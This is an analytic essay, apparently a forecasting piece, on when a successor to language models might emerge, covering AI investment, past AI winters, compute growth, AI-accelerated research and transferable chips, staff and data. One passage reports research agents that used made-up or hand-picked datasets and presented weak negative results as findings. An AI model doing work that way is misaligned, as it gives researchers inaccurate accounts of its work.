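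The movement of people may matter as much as the movement of money. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver has hired senior people from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep, another AI company. A few years ago, such people were unlikely to get a billion-dollar budget for a different approach. AMD's purchase of World Labs shows how such researchers can be drawn away again. Financial Express' *‘Godmother of AI’ is now AMD’s chief scientist* reports that the analyst Patrick Moorhead called the purchase "a talent and model-insight buy", since AMD wants to know which models its future chips will have to run. World Labs' team will continue its model research, but inside a company whose business is selling chips.

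### Whether language models crowd out their successor

Some sceptics think the language model boom has delayed AGI. Chollet claimed in his 2024 interview that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He blamed language models for drawing funding and attention away from other approaches, and the leading companies for no longer publishing openly.

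The complaint about publication is easier to document. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, which Google had published. But OpenAI left GPT-4's size, design and training data out of its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. Such secrecy matters most if the successor to language models needs several ideas that depend on one another. If a company finds the first idea and keeps it secret, everyone else must find it again before they can look for the second. The start-ups don't solve this, because only slightly more than half of the neolabs The Economist counted had published any code. AMI has promised to release its code as open source, but Safe Superintelligence keeps its research so secret that Exame described Nvidia's chance to see it before investing as rare access.

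Chollet's number is harder to defend. He made the claim in June 2024, about nineteen months after ChatGPT launched. Even if every researcher had dropped every other approach on launch day, the field would have lost only about nineteen months by then. He could still be right if he meant the whole delay, including years to come, or if he thought that secrecy does more harm over time. Either way, the figure is a guess about the future, and he gave no calculation for it in the interview.

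It also leaves out what the boom has added to the search. Investors gave AMI a billion dollars when it had no product and a dozen staff, because language models had shown them how valuable AI could be. Without ChatGPT, LeCun might have had less competition for students but much less money to hire them. Some researchers also leave a field on their own when it seems to be finished. In his eighth year of studying language models, Louis Castricato decided that fundamental research on them was over and that the rest was "just applications", and he left his studies to found Overworld.

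Alexander argues that while scaling pays, the laboratories won't turn to rival approaches, because the next dollar earns more on the approach that already works. That explains why a good alternative might be neglected for years, but it also means the neglect lasts only as long as scaling keeps working. Somebody who accepts step 1 of the argument and expects scaling to fail soon should expect the neglect to end soon too, because thousands of well-trained people would then need a new approach. Chollet's claim can support a long delay only if language models go on improving for many years without becoming general. That is possible, and is roughly what Byrnes expects, but it fits badly with the belief that they have already stalled.

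### The two AI winters

But a stall might take the money away at the same time as it frees the researchers. That has happened twice, in periods known as AI winters.

The first came in the mid-1970s. Through the 1960s, the US military's research agency, now called DARPA, had given a few university groups millions of dollars a year with few conditions. Researchers had made very large promises, and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1965 that machines would within twenty years be able to do any work a man can do. Their programs solved small, tidy problems but failed on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew far faster than the size of the problem. The mathematician James Lighthill made this criticism in a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council, and British support for AI then shrank to a few universities. In the United States, Congress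 had pressed the military to pay only for research with a direct military use. Daniel Crevier's history *AI* (1993) describes how DARPA cancelled a speech recognition contract worth $3 million a year at Carnegie Mellon University, after finding that the system understood sentences only when the words came in a particular order.

Money returned around 1980 for a different approach, expert systems, which applied rules that programmers had collected by interviewing specialists. Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* describes an industry that grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Then customers discovered that expert systems were expensive to maintain, couldn't learn, and made absurd mistakes in cases the rules hadn't foreseen. Many ran on specialised computers, and the market for those collapsed in 1987, when cheaper ordinary machines became as fast.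 In the same year a new head of DARPA's computing office, Jack Schwartz, who thought little of expert systems, cut the agency's spending on AI sharply. Hundreds of AI companies had closed or been sold by the early 1990s.

In both winters, some researchers promised more than they delivered, and a few funders lost patience and cut support for the whole field, including researchers who had promised nothing. A sceptic can fairly expect a third winter, but the first two did not last for decades or stop research. Historians usually date the first from 1974 to 1980 and the worst of the second from 1987 to about 1993, so each lasted about six years. In 1986, just before the second winter, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published the paper that popularised backpropagation, the algorithm still used to train neural networks. In 1989, during that winter, LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T's Bell Laboratories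 trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes. The winters and the slow computers of the time mostly delayed the large-scale use of these ideas.

### Why growth has to slow

Even if investors stay enthusiastic, spending can't keep growing at this pace for long, and that is a better argument for a long wait than the fear of another AI winter. The largest companies can just about afford the next thousandfold rise in the cost of a training run, which on Carlini's figures would take it to tens of billions of dollars. Another thousandfold rise would take it to tens of trillions, about the size of the US economy. Spending on data centres faces the same limit. The four companies' $725 billion is 77% more than they spent in 2025, and if it kept growing at that rate it would pass $7 trillion in 2030.

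So growth in spending must slow, and forecasters who make this argument usually expect the slowdown to come between 2028 and 2034. Great commercial success would not delay it for long, because each step costs several times as much as the last. Once spending growth slows, the computation available for AI grows only about as fast as chips improve.

If a dollar buys 40% more computation each year and spending grows 77% a year, computation grows about 2.5-fold a year, and a tenfold increase takes two and a half years. With flat spending, a tenfold increase takes almost seven years. If each tenfold increase also brings a 20% chance of the breakthrough that leads to dangerous AI, much as Davidson treats growth in computation as a series of trials, the cumulative chance reaches one half after about three tenfold increases. That takes about eight years if spending keeps growing at its present pace.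 If spending levels off before AI becomes dangerous, it takes about 21 years from then.

This is some of the best support for step 3, but the same assumptions give a 36% chance of the breakthrough in the next five years at the present pace, and about 15% in any five years after the slowdown. The years before the slowdown are therefore more dangerous, and a person who believes the argument should prepare for them now. The argument is a reason for calm only if the mid-2030s arrive without the breakthrough.

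The argument from slower growth in computation is also hard to use for people who hold the stronger versions of step 1. If the missing piece is an idea that no amount of computation will reveal, as Benson-Tilsen thinks, then slower growth barely affects when somebody finds it. If experiments matter, then what counts is the amount of computation researchers can use, and that would still be enormous. Four companies spending a flat $725 billion a year would add more computing power each year than the year before, because chips keep improving. The argument works best for someone who thinks that scale is most of what is missing.

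### What a stall would do to the money now

A slowdown in growth could set off a collapse. Companies build data centres because they expect demand to keep rising, and investors value the laboratories on the same expectation. If language models visibly stopped getting better, both would revise their plans.

Unlike AI research in 1974, today's AI industry has customers. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) gives the company's annual rate of sales at the end of July. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) relies on unnamed sources, and reports in August had put OpenAI's figure at just over $40 billion. Together, the two companies sell somewhere between $105 billion and $135 billion a year. Businesses that pay for help with programming wouldn't stop paying just because next year's model was no better.

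But they would probably pay less for it. While the best models keep improving, a company can charge more for being ahead. If the models stopped improving, free open-weight models would catch up within about half a year, by AISI's estimate, and prices would fall towards the cost of running the chips. Revenue that pays for research today might then cover little more than electricity and hardware. Laboratories that depend on outside investors would be affected first, and those investors can change their minds quickly. According to The Insider, the Financial Times reported in April 2026 that some investors openly doubted OpenAI's valuation and that the company's $100 billion deal with Nvidia had shrunk considerably. By September, Reuters was relaying a Bloomberg report that OpenAI hoped to raise money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

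Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are much sturdier. They earn most of their money from advertising, shopping, software and cloud services, and their annual reports for 2024 show that their operations brought in about $450 billion in cash between them. That is well short of $725 billion, so even with the growth since then, they couldn't keep raising their spending at the present rate without borrowing heavily. But a search for a successor requires far less. A research programme costing $10 billion a year would take about 2% of that cash. The companies may not want to pay for one after a public disappointment, though. DARPA cut its funding for AI research in 1974 and 1987 even though it could have afforded to continue.

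The start-ups depend more on the language-model boom than their independence suggests. Nvidia has invested in six of the seven companies in the table above, all but General Intuition. Fortune (August 2026) reports in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* that data centres brought in $89 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Language models are behind much of the demand from data centres. AMD is paying for World Labs with its own shares, whose price also depends on the boom. So a large part of the money for replacing language models comes from companies that language models have made rich. If the boom ended, the next round of funding for the alternatives would be in doubt, however good their research looked.

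Some things would soften the effect of a crash on these companies. They already have the money from their latest funding rounds. AMI could spend $200 million a year for five years without raising more, although a company that is multiplying its computing power, as Safe Superintelligence is, will run out sooner. Experiments would also become cheaper. Silver's company will use Nvidia's newest chips in Google's data centres (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*), and after a crash the owners of such chips would be looking for customers. Some investors might even move their money from language models to the alternatives, since the founders of these companies could say that they had been right.

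A rough calculation shows how bad a winter would have to be to matter. It uses the version of Lindy's law that counts research instead of years, and again supposes that the total doubles every five years. All the research so far then amounts to about seven years of work at today's rate, and the median wait is the time needed to do that much again:

| What happens to yearly research | Median wait |
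|---|---|
| It keeps growing as before | 5 years |
| It stays at today's level | 7 years |
| It falls by 80% for six years, then returns to today's level | 12 years |
| It falls by half and stays there | 14 years |
| It falls by 80% and stays there | 36 years |

In this model, a very deep freeze as long as either of the earlier AI winters adds seven years to the wait. Only a permanent collapse pushes the median past two decades. These results depend on the assumed five-year doubling, which Benson-Tilsen would reject. If the original thinking that matters has instead been doubling every twenty years, the median is twenty years even without budget cuts, and 29 years if the effort stops growing.

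## Whether language models speed up the search

How long the search takes also depends on how much each researcher gets done, and language models may already be changing that. Even if language models are too limited to become AGI, they might help researchers find a system that can. Alexander expects them to, and this is one of his reasons for thinking the next breakthrough will come sooner than Lindy's law predicts. Most of the evidence on whether language models speed up research comes from the companies that sell them.

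### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June they had worked less than the people did. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown.

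These figures measure activity, and success is harder to measure. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether other agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But most of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human help. OpenAI also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably include many of the open-ended ones.

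OpenAI sorted its agents' output into phases of research, from deciding what to work on to reporting the results. Very little of it was high-level planning. That is weak evidence by itself, because deciding to drop a project takes one sentence, while coding it takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

Anthropic published its own measure later that month, using a scale from Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision, according to Anthropic's description in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*.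 In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the share Claude led at 1% in March, so almost all of the increase took about five months.

Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages, and says its own models did the rating. The index also measures how closely people supervise the work, not how fast research advances. At AL4 a person still writes the prompt, so Claude could lead 100% of the work while all the new ideas came from people.

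### How much faster research goes

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how much AI helps researchers. At Anthropic, the code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them roughly four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

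Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had sped up its research as a whole was lower than its staff's estimate. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The estimates shrink as they get closer to measuring research progress. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR warns that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. It also criticises Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it automates all of it.

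One reason for the gap between code and progress is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this happened at Anthropic, where human code review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code.

Some forecasters expect AI to overcome such bottlenecks because better models do better research, which produces better models. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong this loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. They measure ability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Their calculation has three parts:

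- Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort has brought about 1% more efficiency.
- Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index.
- Each extra point makes researchers more productive by some percentage, which is the hardest number to measure.

For the loop to return as much as goes into it, that last percentage has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. They estimate that it has been about 9% since coding agents came into use, so the loop returns about 0.6 of what goes in. This makes research faster but is too weak to keep it accelerating by itself. They call the calculation very rough and say that the percentage has been rising, so the loop could pass the threshold soon.

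Even a loop that passed the threshold might not lead to a successor to language models. Cunningham and colleagues consider the case where AI can improve only some of the algorithms that go into a model. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the computation, and AI nearly eliminates the computation that one of them needs. The total falls by about half, and then progress depends on the other process. They call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and less with designing new architectures. A successor might well be a new architecture, or something even harder to check.

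### Agents with an open question

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional money for chips, and internet access. Its task was to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The original researchers rejected both resulting papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

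The agents did all the engineering without help. They also understood the questions and proposed directions much like those of the original researchers. But they ruled out these ideas using small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours, and neither changed its approach fundamentally after that. They finished with more than half of the money for the model unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

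Kirgis and colleagues found nearly all the same problems when they repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, so the failures were probably not specific to one model or its software. The failures are still limited evidence, because the sample was small, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way, and developers have since released better models.

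The agents also worked alone. In a laboratory, a researcher could have told them after ten hours not to drop a promising idea. The test may therefore understate what people and agents can do together, which matters more for the search than what agents can do alone. Kirgis and colleagues respond that many forecasts depend on researchers handing whole projects to agents and judging the results, which is what they tested.

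Models' judgement shows some signs of improving. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared the next step a model chose in research sessions with the step a person chose. The best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But somebody had already picked the topic of each session, and choosing the next step in a project takes less judgement than deciding that a whole field is on the wrong track.

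### From better engineering to a new idea

Byrnes doubts that language models will discover their own successor. In *Foom & Doom 1* he accepts that they will probably help find it, but he doesn't expect them to be fundamentally different from earlier research tools such as Google and PyTorch, a software package for building neural networks.

Past breakthroughs came while researchers' tools were steadily improving, so an estimate based on the gaps between those breakthroughs already includes the effect of better tools. Language models should shorten the estimate only if they raise researchers' productivity faster than earlier tools did. Anthropic judges the improvement to be less than twofold, which could still be faster than usual if it took only a year or two. Byrnes was also writing in 2025, before agents were doing most of the coding at Anthropic.

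He adds that he might not care much even if language models found the successor almost by themselves. He is concerned with what happens afterwards, and many other people already work on the risks before then. That is a reasonable choice of what to study, but the date of the discovery still matters to anyone deciding how soon to prepare.

Alexander thinks finding a successor may mostly be a matter of trying things. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that if scaling stopped working, there would be a few months of confusion while the laboratories tried out their existing proposals for new paradigms. On this view, ideas are plentiful and the slow part is finding out which one works. Agents that write code and run experiments all day would be well suited to that.

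The transformer is a good example for Alexander's side. Its inventors needed only a short training run and a standard translation test to tell that it worked. If the successor also does better than existing models on a small, familiar test, agents could find it by trying thousands of designs.

But a new approach can look worse than the old one for a long time. Neural networks did worse than simpler methods on many tasks until researchers had enough data and fast enough chips, and an agent that kept only the best-scoring designs would have discarded them. Byrnes points out that the curves relating computation to performance differ between the transformer and an older kind of network. So the design that performs best in a small experiment might not perform best at full size.

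Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents were poor at testing, which is the work Alexander's view relies on. If agents tested ideas three times as fast as people but wrongly rejected the right idea half the time, they would find it only one and a half times as fast as people who always recognised it. The speedup could be smaller in practice, because other researchers may not retry an idea that a test has apparently ruled out.

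How much agents help therefore depends on what is missing. If Demski is right that the field advances through changes of recipe like the two since 2022, agents should help a lot, because researchers can test each change on the models they have. If Benson-Tilsen is right that the field is short of original thought about intelligence, more experiments will help little. Byrnes's view is between these. He thinks the missing idea is deep, but he says that progress towards AGI depends on researchers who experiment with toy models, which are small enough to train with little compute. Agents can already write and run many such experiments.

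### What a faster search would save

Amdahl's law turns this disagreement into numbers. Suppose that a search would take *T* years without AI, that experiments take up a share *s* of that time, and that AI makes them *k* times faster while thinking takes as long as before. The search then takes:

*new length = T × (1 − s + s/k)*

If experiments are 60% of a ten-year search, they take six years and thinking takes four. Making the experiments three times faster cuts their six years to two, so the search takes six years in total. Different shares give different results:

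| Experiments' share of a ten-year search | Experiments 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.7 years | 8.2 years | 8 years |
| 40% | 7.3 years | 6.4 years | 6 years |
| 60% | 6 years | 4.6 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 4.7 years | 2.8 years | 2 years |
| 90% | 4 years | 1.9 years | 1 year |

The time saved depends more on the share of the search spent on experiments than on how much faster the experiments become. If experiments take up 20% of a ten-year search, making them instant saves only two years. If they take up 80%, making them three times faster saves more than five.

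Nobody has measured how much of a search like this one is coding, but Anthropic's figures give a rough upper limit for its own research. If AI made coding eight times faster and research as a whole less than twice as fast, coding can't have been more than about 57% of the work. This limit is very uncertain, because the amount of code is a poor measure of speed. Anthropic's research consists largely of improving an existing kind of model, which takes a lot of engineering. Coding is probably a smaller share of the search for a new basic idea, unless Alexander is right that the search is mostly testing.

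The example also assumes that people's labour is what slows experiments down, but experiments often have to wait for chips. OpenAI names computing power as another limit on progress, one that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear. If experiments spend half their time waiting for chips, and agents speed up only the other half, the ten-year search takes eight years instead of six. The full speed-up also may not arrive at the start. If it arrived four years into the search, the remaining six years of work would take 3.6 years, for a total of 7.6 years.

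The formula may also be too pessimistic, because it treats the time needed for thinking as fixed. If agents took over the experiments, a researcher who used to spend 60% of the week on experiments and 40% thinking could spend the whole week thinking, which is two and a half times as many hours. If insight comes from hours of thought, the four years of thinking would shrink too. Benson-Tilsen would expect little gain from this, just as he expects little from adding researchers.

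If a search took 60% as long, as in the example, Lindy's estimate of the median wait for an idea as large as the transformer would fall from nine years to a little over five. If such an idea is equally likely to turn up in any year, the chance of finding it within three years would rise from 21% to 32%. For an idea as large as deep learning, the median wait would fall from 16 years to under ten. For an idea comparable to the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, it would still be about 35 years.

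## What compute, people and data carry over

Whoever finds the key idea for a successor to language models will start with more than the transformer's inventors had in 2017. Since then companies have filled data centres with chips, trained a generation of specialists, collected much of the useful text on the internet, and written software for training very large networks. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that because companies have already scaled up, any leading one willing to bet on a new paradigm could soon give it enough computation to train a model the size of a human brain. Byrnes lists data centres and trained experts among the bottlenecks that language models faced between 2018 and 2023 but the next paradigm won't.

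How much carries over depends on what succeeds language models, though, and Alexander and Byrnes have different successors in mind. Alexander's would use the existing machines about as fully as language models do, while Byrnes's would barely need them.

### Chips and data centres

A data centre's building, power supply and cooling can support almost any kind of computation, but its chips suit a narrower range. Most AI training runs on GPUs, chips originally designed for video games that contain thousands of small multipliers. A GPU multiplies numbers much faster than it can fetch them from memory. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip from 2023, does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second but fetches only about 1.7 × 10¹² numbers in that time. To run at full speed, it has to use each number it fetches about 600 times.

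Multiplying large matrices (tables of numbers) makes that possible. Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about 2*n*³ operations on 2*n*² numbers, so:

*operations per number = 2n³ / 2n² = n*

The chip can run near full speed when it multiplies matrices with 600 rows or more, and transformers consist almost entirely of such multiplications. In a network where each unit connects to a few scattered others, as neurons do, the chip uses each connection strength it fetches for only one multiplication and one addition. It then runs at about 3.4 × 10¹² operations a second, or a third of one percent of its rated speed.

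Developers can recover much of the loss by running many inputs through the same network at once, since each parameter then serves all of them. Companies already serve many chatbot users this way. But it stops working if each copy learns as it goes, because the copies no longer have the same parameters. Sceptics say language models lack this ability to learn on the job, so a successor that had it might run inefficiently on today's chips even if it were otherwise a transformer. Engineers could avoid most of the problem if what each copy learned fitted into a small add-on.

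Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, called this kind of dependence *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argued that a research idea can beat a better one because it suits the chips and software of its day. Her main example is neural networks, which ran too slowly on ordinary processors to show what they could do. She notes that a Google project in 2012 used 16,000 processor cores to train a neural network to recognise cats, and that a year later researchers did a similar task with two cores and four GPUs.

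Software can have the same effect. *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), by Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google, describes the example of capsule networks, a new design for recognising images. The popular programming tools had no fast routine for the networks' main operation, so it ran slowly on chips that could in principle have handled it. Specialised hardware makes it even harder for new designs to compete. In 2024 a start-up called Etched announced a chip that runs only transformers, so a successor with a different design couldn't use it.

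In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the transformer is close to the best design that physics allows. Moving information takes more time and energy than calculating with it, he says, and the transformer combines efficient local calculation with a simple way of pooling distant information. If he is right, a design that departs from it will be slow on any chip. The brain is hard to reconcile with this argument, since it runs on about 20 watts with scattered connections. But the brain stores the strength of each connection where it uses it, whereas a GPU keeps memory and calculation apart, so his argument may show only which design is best for chips like ours.

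A successor to language models that relied on large matrix multiplications could run on the industry's existing computers as soon as a company made some available. Otherwise it would have to run slowly or wait for new chips, which usually take several years to design and manufacture. Companies replace their computers after about five or six years, so if somebody finds a successor in 2040, today's factories, power stations and buildings will carry over but the computers won't.

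### A human lifetime of computation

A commenter on Byrnes's post priced a human lifetime of brain computation, about 3 × 10²³ operations, at $200,000. The largest language model training run that Epoch AI had estimated by September 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 1,600 times as many.

That surplus matters because the first version of a new method is usually inefficient. A reply to *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a brain-like method might at first need 1,000 times as much computation as a brain to match top human experts, and that making it efficient would take a while. A thousand lifetimes of brain computation is 3 × 10²⁶ operations, just under the size of the largest run. So spending on language models may have paid for computers about as large as an inefficient first version would need. At the 2025 price, such a run would cost around $200 million, which few organisations could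 afford.

All of this depends on how many operations a second the brain performs, and nobody knows. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, found that estimates based on the workings of neurons mostly suggest that somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ would be enough. The roboticist Hans Moravec used 10¹³ in 1988, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra later used about 10¹⁵, according to *Moore’s Law*, a wiki page that reproduces some of Alexander's writing. A blog post by geohot (2023), in *A Person of Compute*, counts a computer capable of 9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second as 450 people, which comes to 2 × 10¹⁶ each. If we take a lifetime as a billion seconds, about 32 years, and keep the commenter's price, the results differ enormously:

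| Brain's operations a second | Who uses the figure | Operations in a lifetime | Cost in 2025 | Lifetimes in the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Moravec | 10²² | $7,000 | 50,000 |
| 3 × 10¹⁴ | The commenter (implied) | 3 × 10²³ | $200,000 | about 1,700 |
| 10¹⁵ | Cotra | 10²⁴ | $670,000 | 500 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | geohot | 2 × 10²⁵ | $13 million | 25 |
| 10¹⁷ | Top of Carlsmith's range | 10²⁶ | $67 million | 5 |

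Large companies could afford a lifetime of computation in every row of the table. But if the first version needed a thousand lifetimes, the existing surplus would be enough only in the first two rows. With geohot's figure, a run of that size would take 40 times as much compute as the largest run Epoch had estimated.

A lifetime's computation may also be the wrong basis for the estimate. A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and another of Byrnes's readers asked why the estimate shouldn't lie closer to the computation that evolution used. The commenter gave that possibility some weight, though less, because evolution seems to have been extremely inefficient. According to *Moore’s Law*, Cotra estimated that training a system to match the brain with modern methods would take around 10³³ operations. That is two million times the largest run, and would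 cost hundreds of trillions of dollars at the commenter's price. If a successor needs that much, the data centres built for language models are far from sufficient.

Moravec's own forecast shows the risk of relying on such comparisons. He estimated when computers would be as fast as a brain, and on that basis predicted human-level AI by 2010. Computers reached the projected speed two years early, in 2008, but human-level AI did not appear. The wiki page suggests in Cotra's defence that he overlooked how much more computation it takes to train a system than to run it. A missing key idea would explain the failure just as well.

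### If one gaming card is enough

Byrnes thinks a brain-like system will need much less compute. He guesses that AGI working at human speed will require something like one gaming GPU, both to run and to train from scratch. He puts the training computation at a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so his figure is about 2 × 10²², twice the lifetime figure in the first row of the table.

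The gaming card shouldn't be taken too literally. Nvidia's RTX 4090 does 82.6 trillion operations a second, according to geohot's list, and would need nearly eight years for the training run, or about two if it used its faster low-precision arithmetic. Byrnes says in a footnote that training on a single card might take many months, and that he expects researchers to use about ten H100s. At their rated speed, ten H100s would finish in a little over three weeks. Renting them would cost about $13,000 at the commenter's price, so a graduate student with a modest grant could do it.

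*Foom & Doom 1* doesn't defend the figure and refers readers to an earlier post. There is good reason to doubt it. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 24 billion connections at one byte each, whereas a brain has at least 100 trillion. A thinking machine on one card would therefore have about one connection for every four thousand in the brain. That may be enough, since the brain also uses connections for breathing, balance and much else, but nobody has shown that it is.

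Communication is another difficulty. One of his readers argued that what matters is how many signals a machine can pass between units each second, and said matching the brain would take 5,000 GPUs. The reader got that number from a chatbot and hadn't checked it. It is right if 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's connections each second and a GPU handles 2 × 10¹¹. Carlsmith's range for the brain goes down to 10¹³, which would take only 50 GPUs. The reader concluded that somebody with a GPU or two won't do anything dangerous with a new paradigm, but that assumes a successor must pass signals as the brain does.

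But if Byrnes is right, large data centres would give their owners little advantage in training the first such system. He expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to use the method once it is known, so knowing where the large data centres are would help governments only slightly. The search for the method would also need less money, so a collapse in AI investment would slow it less. Chips would matter again once the system had been trained, because Byrnes expects there to be enough of them already to run hundreds of millions of copies at human speed. That could turn a small group's discovery into a danger to everyone.

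But low compute requirements are also evidence against an early discovery. The commenter who priced a lifetime of computation could say that researchers haven't found a brain-like method because they couldn't afford to test one until recently. Byrnes can't say that so easily. The fastest card that geohot lists for 2016 did 11.3 trillion operations a second, so a hundred of these gaming cards, which a good university laboratory could have bought, could have done 2 × 10²² operations in about seven months. On Byrnes's numbers, then, people have had enough computing power to build AGI for about ten years and haven't found out how, which suggests that the idea is hard to find. On the commenter's number, one attempt with the same cards would have taken more than eight years, so the failure is much weaker evidence that the idea is hard to find.

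The long reply also disputes the order of events. In its account, someone may eventually train superintelligence on a gaming GPU, but more than a year earlier somebody will probably have used a much bigger cluster to train a less efficient system that could automate large parts of AI research. Access to large data centres would therefore still determine who gets there first. Image recognition provides some precedent, since transformers did worse than the older convolutional networks on ordinary amounts of data but better on very large amounts.

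### Researchers and engineers

The industry trained many of its engineers on the job, because few universities taught anyone to run a network across thousands of chips. These engineers know how to divide a model between machines, keep a training run going when chips fail, and find out why the error has stopped falling. They could apply most of this to any large network trained on GPUs, and could start as soon as their employers told them to.

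An earlier change of method suggests that researchers can switch in about two years. In 2012 a deep network won the ImageNet contest, a yearly test of recognising objects in photographs, by a wide margin over teams that used hand-designed features. By 2014 nearly all the leading entrants were using deep networks, including experts who had spent years on other methods. Another switch could take longer, because these researchers had a clear score to convince them and the new method drew on mathematics they already knew.

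Work on language models seems to carry over to world models in a similar way. Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, told the Associated Press that some of the advances behind chatbots can also help to build AI that works as a robot's brain. Language-model specialists would still have to learn to handle the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup when a robot picks up a coffee mug, which Hebert considers much more complex than predicting the next word.

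Brain-like learning would use fewer of these people at first, since its open problems are about how the cortex learns. Byrnes thinks help will come from around 100,000 neuroscience papers that describe the brain in great detail without explaining how it thinks. Once researchers understand the broad outline of how it thinks, he expects them to pick out the remaining tricks from these papers fairly easily. Nobody wrote the papers for language models, so this help doesn't depend on the boom. But researchers can't get the outline from the papers alone, or they would have done so by now.

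Most of the specialists work for companies that sell language models, so they may not be free to use their skills on something new. They will switch when they or their employers see a result that justifies it.

### Data and the means of producing it

Developers started by training language models on text from the internet and books. Meta said in 2024 that it had trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. For post-training, the stage that follows, developers added people's comparisons of answers, problems that a computer can mark, and practice environments in which agents attempt tasks and receive a score.

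An addition to language models could use all the existing training text immediately, but a successor that doesn't learn by imitation might not benefit as much. A language model learns to continue a text as people did in its training data. Byrnes contrasts this with Alice, who hears Bob say something she doesn't understand and answers "huh?" rather than imitating him. He also cites deaf children in Nicaragua, who created a grammatical sign language although nobody had taught them one. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from scratch, and he thinks the existing text would do little to speed that up.

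The long reply disputes this, arguing that basically every paradigm allows people to mix imitation with learning from reward, and that a brain would probably perform better if it could also imitate the best human text on a huge scale. Byrnes answers that a module making Alice repeat whatever she heard would hinder her understanding. But he accepts that it would be useful for her to learn to predict what Bob would say, since she could consult that prediction without acting on it. This is a significant concession, because text is excellent material for learning to predict people. The two sides therefore disagree more about how a successor would use text than about whether text would be useful to it.

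Text would also be useful to a successor to language models. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million by the age of thirty. A successor that learned as efficiently as a person would therefore need only about one part in 30,000 of Llama 3's training text, which a modest library could supply.

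Whether robot data is too scarce also depends on how efficiently the AI learns. In 2023 a large collaboration of laboratories published Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded movements by 22 kinds of robot. The robotics company Generalist said in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of data from real handling of objects. Reading Llama 3's training text aloud would take over a billion hours, so a system that needed as much data as a language model would have thousands of times too little. But a person has been awake for only about 175,000 hours by the age of thirty, so a system that learned as efficiently as a person might already have enough, if the hours were varied enough.

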